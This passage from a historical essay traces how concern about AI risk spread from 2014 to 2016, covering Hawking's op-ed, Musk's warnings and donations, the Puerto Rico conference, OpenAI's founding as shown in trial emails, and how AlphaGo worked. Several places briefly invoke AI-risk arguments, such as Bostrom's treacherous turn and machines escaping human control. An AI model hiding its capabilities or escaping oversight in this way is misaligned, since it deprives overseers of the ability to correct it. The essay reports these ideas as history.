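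Those two institutes were hardly doing any research at the time. CSER's first postdoctoral researchers did not start until September 2015, and FLI was a group of volunteers. So the article was right that there was little serious research, and its list of exceptions was generous. The article was partly an advertisement for organisations that were still being built, though that does not make the authors' concern less sincere.

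### The same text, published twice

*The Atlantic* said that the first version attracted little attention. People who already cared about AI risk did share it, and a few bloggers reposted it. One of them noted that Hawking rarely co-wrote opinion pieces, let alone one tied to a blockbuster.

The *Independent* changed very little in the text. In the version Wei quoted, the authors urged everyone to think about the problem, "not only scientists, industrialists and generals", and the newspaper cut that phrase. It changed the presentation more, putting Hawking's name and photograph at the top, with a headline in quotation marks that made him sound like the only author. The quoted words do not appear in the article.

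This time other publications covered the article. On 3 May the news agency UPI sent out *Stephen Hawking says threat of artificial intelligence a real concern* (Haynes, 2014), which described it as a paper Hawking had written with three others. The NZ Herald reprinted the article, and The Christian Post reported it as a prediction of humanity's possible doom. TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control* carried a picture of Microsoft's assistant Cortana, a character from the video game *Halo*, with a caption saying she would never harm humanity.

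io9's *Stephen Hawking Says A.I. Could Be Our 'Worst Mistake In History'* got the main point backwards in its headline. The authors had written that dismissing the idea of highly intelligent machines could be our worst mistake, not that building them would be. Even people who worked on AI risk began to leave out the other authors. The Future of Humanity Institute listed all four when it reported the first version on its website, but a second notice from the Future of Humanity Institute attributed the whole article to Hawking.

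The reaction is hard to measure because nobody seems to have published a count of articles, shares or searches. At least half a dozen publications reported or reprinted the second version, and there must have been others. Tegmark gives no figure for the op-ed, though he thinks it "helped ignite the public debate". For comparison, he recalls that FLI spotted hundreds of articles about its open letter of January 2015.

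The two versions come close to a natural experiment, since the text and the authors hardly changed. Hawking signed both, but the story spread only when a national newspaper put him in the headline, so his signature alone was not enough. The *Independent* also had a different readership, and by May more people had heard of the film, so the headline may not explain the whole difference.

### What Hawking said afterwards

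Hawking made his best-known remark about AI on 2 December 2014, five months after *Superintelligence* came out, when he said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he was answering a question about his new speech system, which used a basic form of AI and was built by Intel with help from the British company SwiftKey.

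AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) gave Hawking's reasons. He said that the simple AI that already existed had been very useful, but that a more advanced system would take off on its own and redesign itself faster and faster. Humans evolve too slowly to compete, so the system would overtake them. This is Good's idea from 1965, which the op-ed had already used. Hawking's remarks do not depend on the parts of the argument that Bostrom had developed most fully, such as the treacherous turn or the difficulty of giving a machine the right goal. Hawking may have read the book by then, but he did not need it to make these remarks, and the BBC had its own reason to ask him about his speech system.

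Hawking came closer to Bostrom's argument in October 2015, when he answered questions on Reddit. He wrote that the real danger was AI's competence rather than malice, and compared people to ants whose nest lies in the way of a hydroelectric project. He also wrote about convergent goals, an idea he credited to Steve Omohundro. Both ideas are in *Superintelligence*, but they are also in Russell's earlier Edge essay, and Hawking knew Russell and Tegmark well enough to have got them from that essay.

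Tegmark is the likelier source for at least some of Hawking's language. The obituary calls Hawking a long-time collaborator who sometimes answered emails faster than Tegmark's graduate students. Hawking's endorsement of Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0*, which IAI's *Max Tegmark* reproduces, reused the op-ed's last sentence, with an ellipsis where the *Huffington Post* version mentions scientists, industrialists and generals. That sentence, which Tegmark had probably helped to write in 2014, made up most of the endorsement.

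Hawking could draw attention to AI risk whenever he spoke about it, but he was not running a campaign, and AI was only one of his worries. In January 2016, after one of his BBC Reith Lectures, he named nuclear war, global warming and genetically engineered viruses as threats that came from science, according to Slashdot's *Hawking Says Scientific Progress Is Major Source of New Threats To Humanity*. CSER's *Hawking on existential risk, inequality, and humility* (2016) quotes a list of dangers from an article he wrote that December, which runs from climate change to ocean acidification and leaves out AI. He returned to the subject in his last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, but the science writer Michael Brooks found his observations there "curiously prosaic", in a review quoted in Mind Matters' *Stephen Hawking and the AI Apocalypse* (2018).

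### Was a famous name enough?

The BBC interview is good evidence that Hawking could get AI risk into the news by himself. He had no film to comment on this time and said only a few sentences about AI, yet media around the world reported them. But Musk's own warnings had already made headlines that autumn, so the coverage may not have been due to Hawking alone. Silicon Republic's *Stephen Hawking* (2014) mentioned Musk alongside him, and editors may have been readier to run the story by then.

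There are also signs that interest in the op-ed soon faded. BioEdge's *What's the big deal with artificial intelligence?*, written shortly after the *Independent* published the op-ed, said that "nobody seemed too concerned". Two days after the BBC interview, the computer scientist Dowe (2014) wrote in *Is Stephen Hawking right?* that Hawking had "revived the debate", which suggests that it had died down. Neither writer was measuring coverage, and BioEdge may have meant that people read the warning but weren't worried by it. But a short article tied to a film probably wouldn't have held the press's attention for long.

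The op-ed did lead some reporters to people who could tell them more. The website Motherboard interviewed Daniel Dewey of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute about superintelligence as a result, according to the institute's *Daniel Dewey interviewed on existential risk*. This suggests that Hawking could get a reporter interested, but the reporter then needed someone to explain the problem more fully than the article did. Before July 2014 there was no authoritative book to turn to.

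Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, began *Time to Talk Intelligently About AI* (2014) with the warnings by Musk and Hawking and the films *Her* and *Transcendence*. He objected that both confused intelligence with autonomy by assuming that a clever computer would form its own goals. The op-ed contains no answer to this objection because it does not discuss goals. The objection does not apply to Bostrom's paperclip example, in which the machine's makers chose its goal.

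By early 2015 writers were drawing on Bostrom and Hawking for different purposes. MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* quotes the question that Edge asked nearly 200 intellectuals that January. The question took the word "superintelligence" from Bostrom and a headline from Hawking. In *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines*, The Week reported that Bostrom's concerns had gone mainstream, but it expected people at technology conferences to name Hawking, Bill Gates and Musk.

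Without the book, the press would probably still have covered AI risk in short bursts whenever someone as famous as Hawking spoke about it. The book made it easier to write longer pieces between those bursts. But FLI's work could also have sustained interest in the subject. Its founders started the institute before they could have read the book, and they spent the rest of 2014 organising a conference for AI researchers.

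## Elon Musk's warnings, the Puerto Rico conference and OpenAI

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter a month after it came out. Within a year and a half he had warned about AI many times, given $10 million for research on it and helped to found OpenAI. But Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, had talked to Musk about the danger at least six months before the book appeared, so Musk would have done some of this without it.

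### A danger that could follow people to Mars

Hassabis met Musk at a conference organised by Peter Thiel's investment fund, which had put money into both their companies. He then visited the SpaceX factory, where the two had lunch. Musk explained that he wanted to settle Mars so that people would survive a disaster on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people to Mars and destroy them there, according to *Ego, fear and money*, a *New York Times* article by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023).

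Musk had not thought of this. Isaacson (2023) writes in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from his biography of Musk, that Musk sat in silence for almost a minute. Musk then invested $5 million in DeepMind so that he could monitor its work.

Isaacson dates the meeting to 2012, and Metz and colleagues also put it about two years after DeepMind's founding in 2010. Keach Hagey's biography of Altman gives 2013. Both dates precede the book, so Musk's first serious worry about AI did not depend on it.

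The story flatters Hassabis, who is probably one of its sources. But Musk made much the same point himself in October 2014, when an interviewer asked whether people could use his rockets to escape killer robots. Business Insider's *ELON MUSK* reported that he thought such a disaster would more likely than not follow them from Earth.

### What Musk said before and after the book

Musk soon began raising the danger with his friend Larry Page, Google's co-founder, but he said almost nothing about it in public until 2014. Most of the dates here come from a list of his statements that the website Emerj later compiled.

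| Date | Occasion | What Musk said or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 April 2014 | Video for *Inc.* magazine | Joked about the *Terminator* films while discussing AI |
| 17 June 2014 | CNBC interview | Said he invested in AI companies to keep an eye on them |
| 2–3 August 2014 | Twitter | Recommended *Superintelligence* |
| 6 October 2014 | *Vanity Fair* conference | Described a machine that gets rid of spam by getting rid of people |
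| 24 October 2014 | Talk at MIT | Compared building AI to summoning a demon and asked for regulation |
| November 2014 | Comment on Edge, soon removed | Gave five to ten years until something seriously dangerous might happen |
| 15 January 2015 | FLI announcement | Gave $10 million for research |
| January and February 2015 | Twitter | Recommended Tim Urban's posts on superhuman AI |
| 29 March 2015 | Boao Forum in China | Said people should put far more effort into AI safety than into advancing AI |
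| July 2015 | Twitter | Asked followers to sign a letter against autonomous weapons |
| 10 September 2015 | CNN interview | Said the danger was a hidden bank of servers, not a walking robot |

The CNBC interview took place on 17 June 2014, according to Weiss (2014) in *Elon Musk*, an article for *Entrepreneur* dated the next day. *Superintelligence* went on sale in Britain 16 days after the interview. Musk mentioned his stakes in DeepMind and Vicarious, a San Francisco company that aimed to build a computer able to think like a person. He said he had not bought them to make money and that AI might have a dangerous outcome. When his surprised hosts asked why, he mentioned *Terminator*. He said "I don't know" when they asked what people could do about it.

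Musk might have seen an advance copy of *Superintelligence* by then, but nothing he said on CNBC suggests it. He was worried, but he didn't explain why a machine would harm anyone.

In his tweet about the book, posted on the night of 2–3 August, Musk called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In another, he hoped people were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system.

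Two months later he described the danger in terms very close to Bostrom's. At the *Vanity Fair* conference he imagined a superintelligence whose utility function did not suit humanity. If its task was to get rid of spam email, it might conclude that the best method was to get rid of people. This is Bostrom's paperclip example with a different task. Musk also mentioned machines that improve themselves. In March 2015 he told Robin Li, the head of the Chinese search company Baidu, that a machine might quickly surpass people once it had matched them. None of these ideas appears in his recorded statements from before August 2014.

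Bostrom is the obvious source of Musk's arguments about AI risk, but Musk had others. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over* noted that he also recommended James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, which covers self-improving machines and had been on sale since October 2013. Hassabis and Shane Legg could have explained the same ideas to him. Still, Musk had known Hassabis for a year or more when he talked about *Terminator* on CNBC. His arguments changed after he read *Superintelligence*, so the book probably supplied at least some of the new ones.

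*Superintelligence* can't have given Musk his sense of urgency, because he expected trouble decades sooner than the survey Bostrom had cited would suggest. In an Edge comment on Jaron Lanier's essay about the "myth" of AI, he wrote that there was a risk of something seriously dangerous happening within five years, or ten at most. According to the text preserved in the post *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, he explained that nobody without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind could know how fast the field was moving. He had meant the comment to be private, according to SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI*, which makes it less likely that he was exaggerating for effect.

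The remark that got the most attention drew little on either source. At MIT, Musk said that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon", and compared AI's makers to the man in a horror story who is sure that his pentagram and holy water will control it. Emerj suggests that he got the image from *Daemon*, a Daniel Suarez novel that came up in the replies to his August tweet. Newspapers around the world repeated the remark, whereas the CNBC interview had drawn little attention. The remark also spread further than the spam example, although that example explained the danger better.

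Without *Superintelligence*, Musk would probably still have given some prominent warning about AI by early 2015, though perhaps a few months later and with less of an argument behind it. He had already started talking about the issue in June, DeepMind was making rapid progress, and journalists who had heard him call AI dangerous once would have asked again. Other evidence suggests that the book prompted him to speak out. He wrote in the Edge comment that he had never raised the issue until recently, a line that TechRadar's *Elon Musk warns technology could kill us in five years* quoted. On CNBC he had been explaining his investments, whereas he brought up the book on Twitter without anyone asking, and he kept returning to the subject afterwards.

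### Researchers and worriers in Puerto Rico

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its first conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Its title, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", meant that AI researchers could accept the invitation without declaring any fear of AI. FLI's *AI conference* (2015) describes the guests as leading builders of AI from universities and companies, and experts in economics, law and ethics. Musk and all three of DeepMind's founders attended, as did the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden and Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI, the society whose panel had played down the danger in 2009.

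The two groups had seldom met before. The participants' biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) list a co-creator of Photosynth, software that turns photographs into 3D scenes, just before Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute, who was looking for ways to map human values onto an artificial mind.

FLI designed the event to make frank discussion easier. It kept journalists out, did not make the conference public until it was over, and promised not to share anyone's statements without permission (Future of Life Institute, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico*, 2015). A professor could therefore call the danger real, or call it nonsense, without being quoted in a newspaper. The organisers also asked for research topics instead of a verdict on how worried people should be. Max Tegmark later wrote in *Life 3.0* that he wanted to move the conversation from worrying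 to working.

The open letter that followed was deliberately mild. It called for research to make AI systems robust and beneficial, so that they do what people want, and did not mention extinction or superintelligence. Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman, Hawking and Musk signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the best-known researchers in deep learning. More than 8,000 people eventually signed.

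Hinton and Bengio had been sceptical of Legg's forecast, and they could sign the letter without changing their minds, since hardly any engineer opposes making systems robust. The attached list of research priorities discussed how to keep control of very capable machines, but it also covered self-driving cars, employment and the law. The letter's main effect was probably to make researchers feel freer to discuss AI safety. After January 2015, a young researcher who wanted to work on it could point to a document that the leaders of the field had signed.

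The Puerto Rico conference would very likely have taken place without *Superintelligence*. FLI's founders already had an institute and Jaan Tallinn's money, and they wanted to reach the audience it drew. Stuart Russell's proposal for a research retreat was also older than the book.

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute lists one of its members as an organiser of the conference and author of its technical agenda. This was presumably Daniel Dewey, who wrote the research priorities with Russell and Tegmark. The institute also records that a member gave a keynote speech (Future of Humanity Institute, 2015). But Bostrom and his colleagues could have gone to Puerto Rico without the book. The book more likely affected who else attended, because some busy people may have accepted the invitation after reading it or hearing about it, though nobody seems to have asked the guests whether they did.

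### Ten million dollars

FLI announced on 15 January 2015 that Musk was giving it $10 million. It invited research proposals, received nearly 300, and in July chose 37 projects to share about $7 million, an average of about $190,000 each. They included Russell's project on value alignment. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a centre on AI policy. Although the total was small for a technology company, it was very large for a subject that so few people were working on.

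It is harder to tell whether Musk would have made his gift without *Superintelligence* than whether the conference would have taken place. Musk had been worried about AI since meeting Hassabis, and had already spent $5 million because of it. FLI offered him a gathering of eminent researchers and a list of things for them to work on, a much better opportunity than any earlier donor had had. These are good reasons to think he would have given something without the book.

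But before Musk read the book, he had only invested in companies building AI, so that he could watch them. In June 2014 he had no idea what anyone could do about the danger. Seven months later he was paying for research on how to control it. *Superintelligence* is largely about why that research has to come first, so it may well have persuaded him that watching was not enough. The conference could also have persuaded him, and there is no good way to separate their effects. Without the book, a gift from Musk in 2015 still looks more likely than not, but it might have been smaller or later, and FLI could have funded few of the 37 projects without his money.

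### The loss of DeepMind and the quarrel with Page

Musk lost his inside view of DeepMind when Google bought the company. At the end of 2013, he and the investor Luke Nosek heard that a sale was coming and tried to raise enough money to stop it. Isaacson writes that the two spent an hour in an upstairs closet at a party in Los Angeles, talking to Hassabis over Skype. "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," Musk told him. They failed to stop the sale. Musk made a profit from it but was unhappy.

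When Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, he traced his alarm about companies controlling powerful AI to this sale, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Sues OpenAI, Altman for Breaching Founding Mission*. He accused OpenAI of abandoning the charitable purpose he had helped found it to serve. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026, and his testimony and the exhibits are now among the best evidence of why OpenAI was founded.

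"The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'," Musk testified in court, according to Roytburg's *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026). Page supposedly used the word, which means someone biased in favour of their own species, during an argument at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley. Page expected people to merge with intelligent machines and thought that the best kind of mind should win. Musk said that the machines would destroy humanity. According to Emirates 24|7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Page thought even human extinction would be fine so long as AI survived. This is Musk's account of a former friend, and Page did not give his own version in court.

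Whether the quarrel could have led to OpenAI depends on the date of the party. Isaacson gives 2013. Metz and colleagues, who spoke to two of the guests, give July 2015, when Musk was celebrating his forty-fourth birthday. Musk also said 2015 in court. The later date is more likely. Isaacson's order of events is unreliable elsewhere too. He has Musk appealing to President Obama in May 2015, after the only meeting of Google's AI ethics board, but that meeting took place in August 2015.

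The later date undermines Musk's story. Sam Altman had proposed a new AI laboratory to him in May 2015, and Musk had agreed to a detailed plan in June, so the two were already preparing to compete with Google before a July party. If Isaacson is right that the party was in 2013, the insult came first, but Musk waited two years to act on it. The insult may have hardened his resolve, and he called it "the last straw", but it did not start the project. The August board meeting did not start it either, although Hassabis suspected that Musk and Hoffman had used what they heard there.

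Musk's longer disagreement with Page is a better explanation. Isaacson writes that Musk had raised the danger with Page almost obsessively since his first conversation with Hassabis, and that Page always dismissed it. Musk also met alone with Obama to propose regulation, and came away thinking that the president understood but would do nothing. Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it's not OK to 'loot a charity'* reports that he told the court he had had "extreme concerns about AI for a very long time", and that he turned to the subject in earnest when neither Google nor Obama acted on the risks.

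### From Altman's email to a rival laboratory

The emails between Musk and Altman deserve more weight than the testimony, because the two men wrote them at the time and did not expect a jury to read them. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* starts with an email from Altman on 25 May 2015. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had decided that almost certainly no one could. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, someone other than Google should do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation."

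In June Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. The laboratory would start with seven to ten people, aim to create the first general AI, and treat safety as a "first-class requirement". He and Musk would oversee it with three others, including Bill Gates. "Agree on all," Musk answered. Later that summer they had dinner with several researchers at the Rosewood hotel in Silicon Valley, where they discussed whether a few AI systems controlled by large companies would be safer than many independent ones. They chose many independent systems, which they thought could keep one another in check.

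Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* lists exhibits from the 2026 trial, including an October email in which Altman suggested that Musk commit $100 million and that the two of them form a safety board. The board would act as a "second key" before the laboratory released anything dangerous. In November Musk proposed the name Freemind, to contrast with what he called DeepMind's one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach. He also decided to make his involvement public, though it would take time from SpaceX and Tesla. He wrote that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term threat to humanity's existence, "action should follow belief".

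Musk thought $100 million would sound hopeless beside the budgets of Google and Facebook, so he told the others to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever nobody else provided. By the time he left in 2018, he had given at least $38 million. OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015. That morning, Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone on the team, and he wanted to raise their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year to keep them.

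Musk came to see DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who had first warned him about AI, as a large part of the danger. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy won. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* found that fear of Hassabis was one of the main themes of the trial documents.

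These emails express two fears, that people will lose control of a machine and that one company or person will keep control of it and rule everyone else. Musk's dislike of Google and the name Freemind mostly reflect the second fear. The safety board reflects the first, as does an exchange from January 2016, after a correspondent warned Musk that giving AI away might make the world less safe. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading researcher, replied that if machines might improve very suddenly, it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk answered "Yup."

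### Would OpenAI have existed without the book?

None of the 2015 emails in the collection mentions Bostrom or *Superintelligence*. The people involved have also explained OpenAI's founding without referring to the book. In April 2016 a journalist asked Musk about Mark Zuckerberg calling his fears "hysterical". Musk replied that AI was a double-edged sword, that people should approach it with caution, and that no one company or person should control it. He said this was why they had created OpenAI. Ten years later he gave the editor of *The Economist* the same reason, saying he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total grip on the field, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). In an interview with Fortune, Hassabis likewise said that DeepMind's sale led Musk and Altman to join forces.

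Some of this evidence is less independent than it looks. Musk's case against OpenAI rested on his claim to have founded a charity to protect the world from companies like Google, so he had a reason to stress Google in court. OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that he was resentful after losing a struggle for control, and he now runs a for-profit AI company of his own. The jury rejected his suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but a verdict about OpenAI's change of structure does not settle what motivated Musk in 2015. The strongest evidence predates both the lawsuit and the book. At the end of 2013, Musk tried to buy a leading AI laboratory to keep it away from Google, and starting a new one was the natural next step once that failed.

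The book's absence from the emails proves little by itself, because two people who have read a book and agree with it don't need to tell each other what it says. Altman had praised *Superintelligence* on his blog three months before he wrote to Musk, and the proposal came from him. If the book influenced OpenAI's founding, it may have done so at least as much through Altman as through Musk. But Altman's interest also had other sources, and he later credited Yudkowsky with a critical part in the decision to found OpenAI.

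The plan for OpenAI also fit poorly with the book, because Bostrom feared that rival projects would race each other and neglect safety, and OpenAI's founders set out to create a rival to the leading project. They may have taken from him the idea that the first superintelligence could decide everyone's future, which makes who builds it an urgent concern. But Hassabis held that view too, and had told Musk enough about DeepMind's ambitions for Musk to reach that conclusion without Bostrom.

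Musk would probably have backed a competitor to DeepMind within a year or two even if Bostrom had never published *Superintelligence*. It is much less certain that the competitor would have been OpenAI. OpenAI depended on Altman's proposal in May, a handful of researchers who could have stayed at Google or gone to Facebook, and a promise from Sutskever that Altman confirmed only on the day of the announcement. If the effort had been delayed by a few months, a different team might have formed, or none at all.

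OpenAI also did less to publicise AI risk at its launch than its founders' private worries might suggest. Musk wanted the announcement to win over the public, and he told Altman that everyone would read the opening paragraphs and the press would quote mostly from them. Both men's drafts of those paragraphs focused on the benefits of AI and the importance of sharing them, and neither draft mentioned that AI might be dangerous.

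## AlphaGo's victories in 2016

On 27 January 2016, less than seven weeks after OpenAI's launch, DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten a professional Go player. In March, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, while tens of millions of people watched. DeepMind had been building programs that taught themselves to play games since before *Superintelligence* came out, and nothing suggests that the book changed the dates of these matches. AlphaGo therefore belongs in the baseline, but its effect on concern about AI risk is less clear. The match with Lee may have made people more afraid of losing control of AI, or only led them to expect faster progress.

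### Why Go had resisted computers

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround empty space and capture each other's stones. A computer could in principle play perfectly by examining every possible sequence of moves, but there are far too many. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) gives rough figures of 35 legal moves a turn and 80 turns a game for chess, which makes about 35⁸⁰, or 10¹²³, possible games. For Go, the figures are 250 moves and 150 turns, which makes about 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰.

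Chess programs avoid the problem by looking a limited number of moves ahead and then estimating who is winning, largely by adding up the value of the pieces. Adding up pieces doesn't work in Go, because a stone's value depends on all the other stones and on whether the opponent will eventually capture it.

Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) described the best method for computer Go available in July 2014, the month *Superintelligence* came out. They had worked on a Go program called Fuego and had given up on teaching it to judge positions. Instead, it played random moves from the current position to the end of the game, many times over, and counted how often it won. A move that led to a win in 73% of the random games looked better than one that did so in 54%. Using this method, called Monte Carlo tree search, Fuego had beaten a world-class professional on a small board in 2009. On the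 full board, the best programs still played only like strong amateurs, and progress had slowed.

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

DeepMind kept the tree search and added two neural networks. The policy network proposed promising moves, so the program could ignore most of the 250. The value network estimated who would win from a given position, so the program did not have to follow every line of play to the end.

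Silver and colleagues trained the policy network on 30 million positions from human games, until it could predict the player's next move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier program. They then made a copy, had it play against older versions of itself, and adjusted it to make winning moves more likely. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

The value network was harder to train. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone but share the same result, so the network memorised the games instead of learning to judge positions. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. Silver and colleagues fixed this by training it on 30 million positions, each from a separate game that the program played against itself. The error was then 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

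The tree search used both networks. It gave each possible move a score, which in simplified form is

score = Q + P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the lines the program has examined after that move, P is the probability the policy network gives the move, and N is the number of times the program has tried it. Suppose the program has tried an obvious move (P = 0.6) 11 times and a less obvious one (P = 0.3) twice. The obvious move gets a bonus of 0.6/12 = 0.05, and the less obvious one gets 0.3/3 = 0.10. The program will try the less obvious move next unless that move's average result is more than 0.05 worse. It therefore starts with moves a human expert might play but goes on to test others.

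At the end of each line of play, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one quick simulated game. After the search, it played the move it had examined most often. The network that imitated people was a weaker player than the one that had improved through self-play, but it worked better for proposing moves. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a more varied set of good moves.

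AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It selected positions more intelligently and evaluated them more precisely, and it had learned to do both. Silver and Hassabis (2016) stressed in DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo*, that these methods were general, and they hoped to extend them to problems such as modelling the climate and analysing diseases. This made the result more relevant to AGI than another win through fast calculation would have been.

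### Results that came early

| Opponent | Place and dates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fan Hui, European champion | London, 5–9 October 2015 | 5–0 |
| Lee Sedol | Seoul, 9–15 March 2016 | 4–1 |
| Ke Jie, ranked first in the world | Wuzhen, China, 23–27 May 2017 | 3–0 |

DeepMind played Fan Hui in private and kept the result secret until its paper was ready. According to Silver and colleagues, experts had thought a program was at least ten years away from beating a professional. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, had guessed "maybe ten years", though he said he did not like making predictions. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom extended the recent rate of improvement and also got about a decade. DeepMind beat Fan less than a year and a half after Coulom's guess.

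Even after the announcement, many people expected Lee to win because he was far stronger than Fan Hui. Lee said he was confident. According to Pacific Standard's *The Artificial Intelligence That Solved Go*, Toby Manning, who had refereed the London match, would "probably" have bet on the human, but not much money. Hyung Gu Lynn, writing when Lee was 2–0 down, recalled that the top professionals had expected an overwhelming human victory. AlphaGo therefore surprised people twice within two months, first with the announcement and then in a public match.

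### A hundred million viewers and a trillion won

Gibney, in *What Google's winning Go algorithm will do next*, gave a reported audience of 100 million. Taylor (2016), in *The Concept of 'Cat Face'*, gave a more cautious figure of tens of millions watching live online. Both may be right if the larger figure includes television viewers and people who saw only part of the match. Even the lower figure is very large for an event about AI, and the match also made the front page of the *New York Times*.

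The reaction was strongest in South Korea, Lee's home country. The South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* quotes a Korean headline about the "Horrifying Evolution" of AI. It also quotes a newspaper's Go correspondent, who said "many people drank alcohol" the night after a defeat. But Koreans also flocked to Go schools, according to Gizmodo Australia, and a *Korea Herald* editorial urged the country to pursue AI.

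On 17 March, two days after the last game, President Park Geun-hye announced that the government would spend 1 trillion won on AI research over five years. GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research* reported that the money would support a research centre that several companies were setting up near Seoul. At $840 million, the plan was worth 84 times what Musk had given the Future of Life Institute (FLI) for AI safety research.

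Park called her country "ironically lucky", because the "AlphaGo shock" had taught it the importance of AI "before it is too late" (Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover*). She seems to have meant too late to compete, since in the same speech she called AI a possible blessing and "the fourth industrial revolution". Behind the Black's *South Korea commits almost a billion dollars to AI research*, a blog post quoting *Nature*, mentions widespread public concern about what AI could do and a spate of headlines about South Korea falling behind in a crucial industry. The government could hardly have drawn up a plan of this size in two days, so officials had probably been working on one already. The match may have made the plan larger, or only given Park a good moment to announce it.

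In May 2017, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie in China at a summit that Google held with Chinese sports authorities. That July, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. This plan too must have taken more than two months to prepare, so AlphaGo was at most one influence among several. Both governments treated AI as something their countries needed more of, which is good evidence that expectations had risen, but not that officials feared losing control of AI.

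### Did viewers become afraid?

The best direct evidence of fear comes from *Us vs. Them* (2017), a study of reactions to the Seoul match based on interviews with 22 people. They tended to talk about AlphaGo as an "other", as though it were comparable to a person, and feared that it might become a threat to their existence. These people connected a board game with something like AI risk, but 22 interviews can't show how common the fear was, how long it lasted, or how many of the interviewees had felt it before the match.

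Many people elsewhere were already worried about AI before the match. In 2015, after Hawking's and Musk's warnings but before DeepMind announced AlphaGo, the British Science Association reported that one in three people thought the rise of AI was a threat to humanity. A poll that found the same level of fear in April 2016 would therefore be little evidence that the match had caused it. To measure the match's effect, a pollster would have had to question the same people in both February and April. The pollster would also have had to ask separately how soon they expected powerful AI and whether they thought people could control it.

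Coverage also varied by country, with the Chinese press more likely than the American press to present AlphaGo as unthreatening. How much the match frightened readers evidently depended partly on what they already believed about machines and about Go.

Some American coverage was alarming. The physicist Marcelo Gleiser, in *Is the Fear of Intelligent Machines Justified?*, complained of "near-apocalyptic hubris" in the news and pointed out that the human player who was supposedly the best in the world ranked fifth on one list. On the day of the first game, Michigan Public's *Computer beats human in Go* (2016) asked whether people should be scared or excited, and mentioned science fiction about machines taking over the world.

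CSET's *Contending Frames* searched more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 for four ways of presenting AI: competition between countries or companies, killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work. Competition was the most common. This is only a rough guide to how journalists covered AI risk, because an article about killer robots may be about weapons that remain under human command, and a nine-year total can't isolate the effect of AlphaGo's week-long match in March 2016. But it fits what happened in South Korea, where discussion soon turned from shock to how the country could catch up.

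### What the worriers saw

Yudkowsky was alarmed before the Seoul match began. On the day of DeepMind's announcement, he wrote on Facebook that the result was a sign that little time remained, which Deep Blue and self-driving cars had not been. He thought it had come at least ten years ahead of the trend in computer Go. He also thought it suggested that human intelligence was less complicated than people supposed and that existing algorithms had begun to capture something basic about it.

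During the match Yudkowsky wrote a longer essay, *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, which FLI published on 15 March (Yudkowsky 2016). It starts from the fact that AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin. If one move gave a 95% chance of winning by half a point and another gave an 85% chance of winning by 20 points, AlphaGo would choose the first, whereas a human player might prefer the safety of a big lead. Commentators had therefore thought Lee was level or ahead when he may have been losing steadily.

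Yudkowsky used this to illustrate two older arguments about AI risk. The first is that even experts may fail to foresee what a system will do to maximise its objective, because they expect it to keep features of human play, such as building up territory, that aren't part of that objective. The second is that people facing a more intelligent opponent may not know that anything is wrong until they have lost. This argument resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn, but Yudkowsky said that AlphaGo was probably not hiding its strength. It probably had no model of human beings, and played as though against another copy of itself.

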